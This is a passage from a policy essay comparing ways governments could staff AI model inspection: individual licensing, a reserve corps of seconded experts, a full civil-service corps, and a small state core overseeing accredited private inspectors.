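| Individual licensing | Company staff who approve unsafe work without personal consequences | No agreed examination, and no new state experts | Once experts agree on what to examine |

Licensing helps least when a government lacks experts, because a licence adds no one to its staff. It could give a company's engineers a reason to refuse to approve a dangerous model, just as it gives engineers who seal drawings a reason to refuse an unsafe design. But a licence certifies competence, so it needs a settled body of knowledge even more than a corps does. A corps can retrain its members when methods change, whereas a licensing board would have to decide which licence holders were no longer competent.

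SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* reports that an executive order bars the American government from requiring AI developers to obtain licences or approval in advance. The order concerns permission for companies, not the qualifications of their engineers. ARI asks each company to name an officer responsible for its safety plan, which is closer to the engineer's seal. The officer would not have to pass an examination, but people would know whom to question after a failure.

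Mid-career secondment brings in people who have recently worked on the newest models. LawAI prefers it for emergencies, arguing that hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much and that the most current knowledge is usually outside government. It proposes a National AI Reserve Corps whose members would keep their ordinary jobs, obtain security clearance in advance and practise together perhaps twice a year, and could serve up to 130 days a year. Without such preparation, even the government's faster hiring methods usually take three to six months.

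The reservists would often be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals, and many would own shares in these companies. LawAI suggests keeping reservists away from certain information and decisions, which is easier in a short crisis than in routine inspection. One existing exchange programme avoids part of the problem by excluding profit-making companies, but that also excludes many of the people the government needs. Secondment therefore suits emergencies and teaching better than routine inspection.

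A full corps is the best of the four at keeping experience inside the state, but also the slowest. Creating one also assumes that the work will still need a separate body of officials in twenty years. A government could save some time by using existing universities. In December 2022 the United States authorised a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" for the defence department. Despite its name, it is a scholarship that pays for up to five years of university in return for the same number of years of civilian service, according to IEEE-USA InSight. France could build on the corps of engineers in statistics, economics and data provided for in the 2025 decree from the Ministère de l'Action publique, since their training is closer to AI testing than that of bridge engineers.

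The small state core is the most promising design for the next few years. In ARI's version, government examiners would at first inspect every leading company. If enough competent private inspectors appeared, the government would approve them one field at a time, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government and an approved inspector of the company's choice would then each examine the company. In the final stage, two private inspectors would do most of the inspections, one chosen by the company and the other assigned by the government. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review.

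ARI expects the government's limit to be "volume, not competence". That may be optimistic, given how few experts governments have now, but it explains which tasks ARI would delegate. Private inspectors could check whether a company follows its safety plan, but only the government would set the standards, decide whether the plan is good enough and impose penalties. Prussia, by contrast, let the boiler associations inspect and engineers write most of the rules. ARI would also send the companies' fees through a public fund and limit how much of an inspector's income could come from one company, so inspectors would have less reason to please the companies they inspect.

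A rival proposal would give industry a larger role. Lawfare published an early version in April 2026, which called for a self-regulatory body like FINRA under federal supervision. Google and the head of Google DeepMind later backed similar ideas. Such a body could pay better than a ministry and might therefore find staff sooner. But if the companies fund it and the government has no experts of its own, federal supervisors may be able to do little more than read its reports.

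ARI guards against this by having government examiners permanently carry out a share of the inspections in every field. The examiners would keep their skills and could check private inspectors' work by repeating it. This needs far fewer people than a full corps. Hiring twenty people a year, with 10% of staff leaving annually, would give about 82 staff after five years. A government could employ them on corps terms, with protected grades and a commitment to serve, and recruit the first ones from universities and companies without waiting for a school to open.
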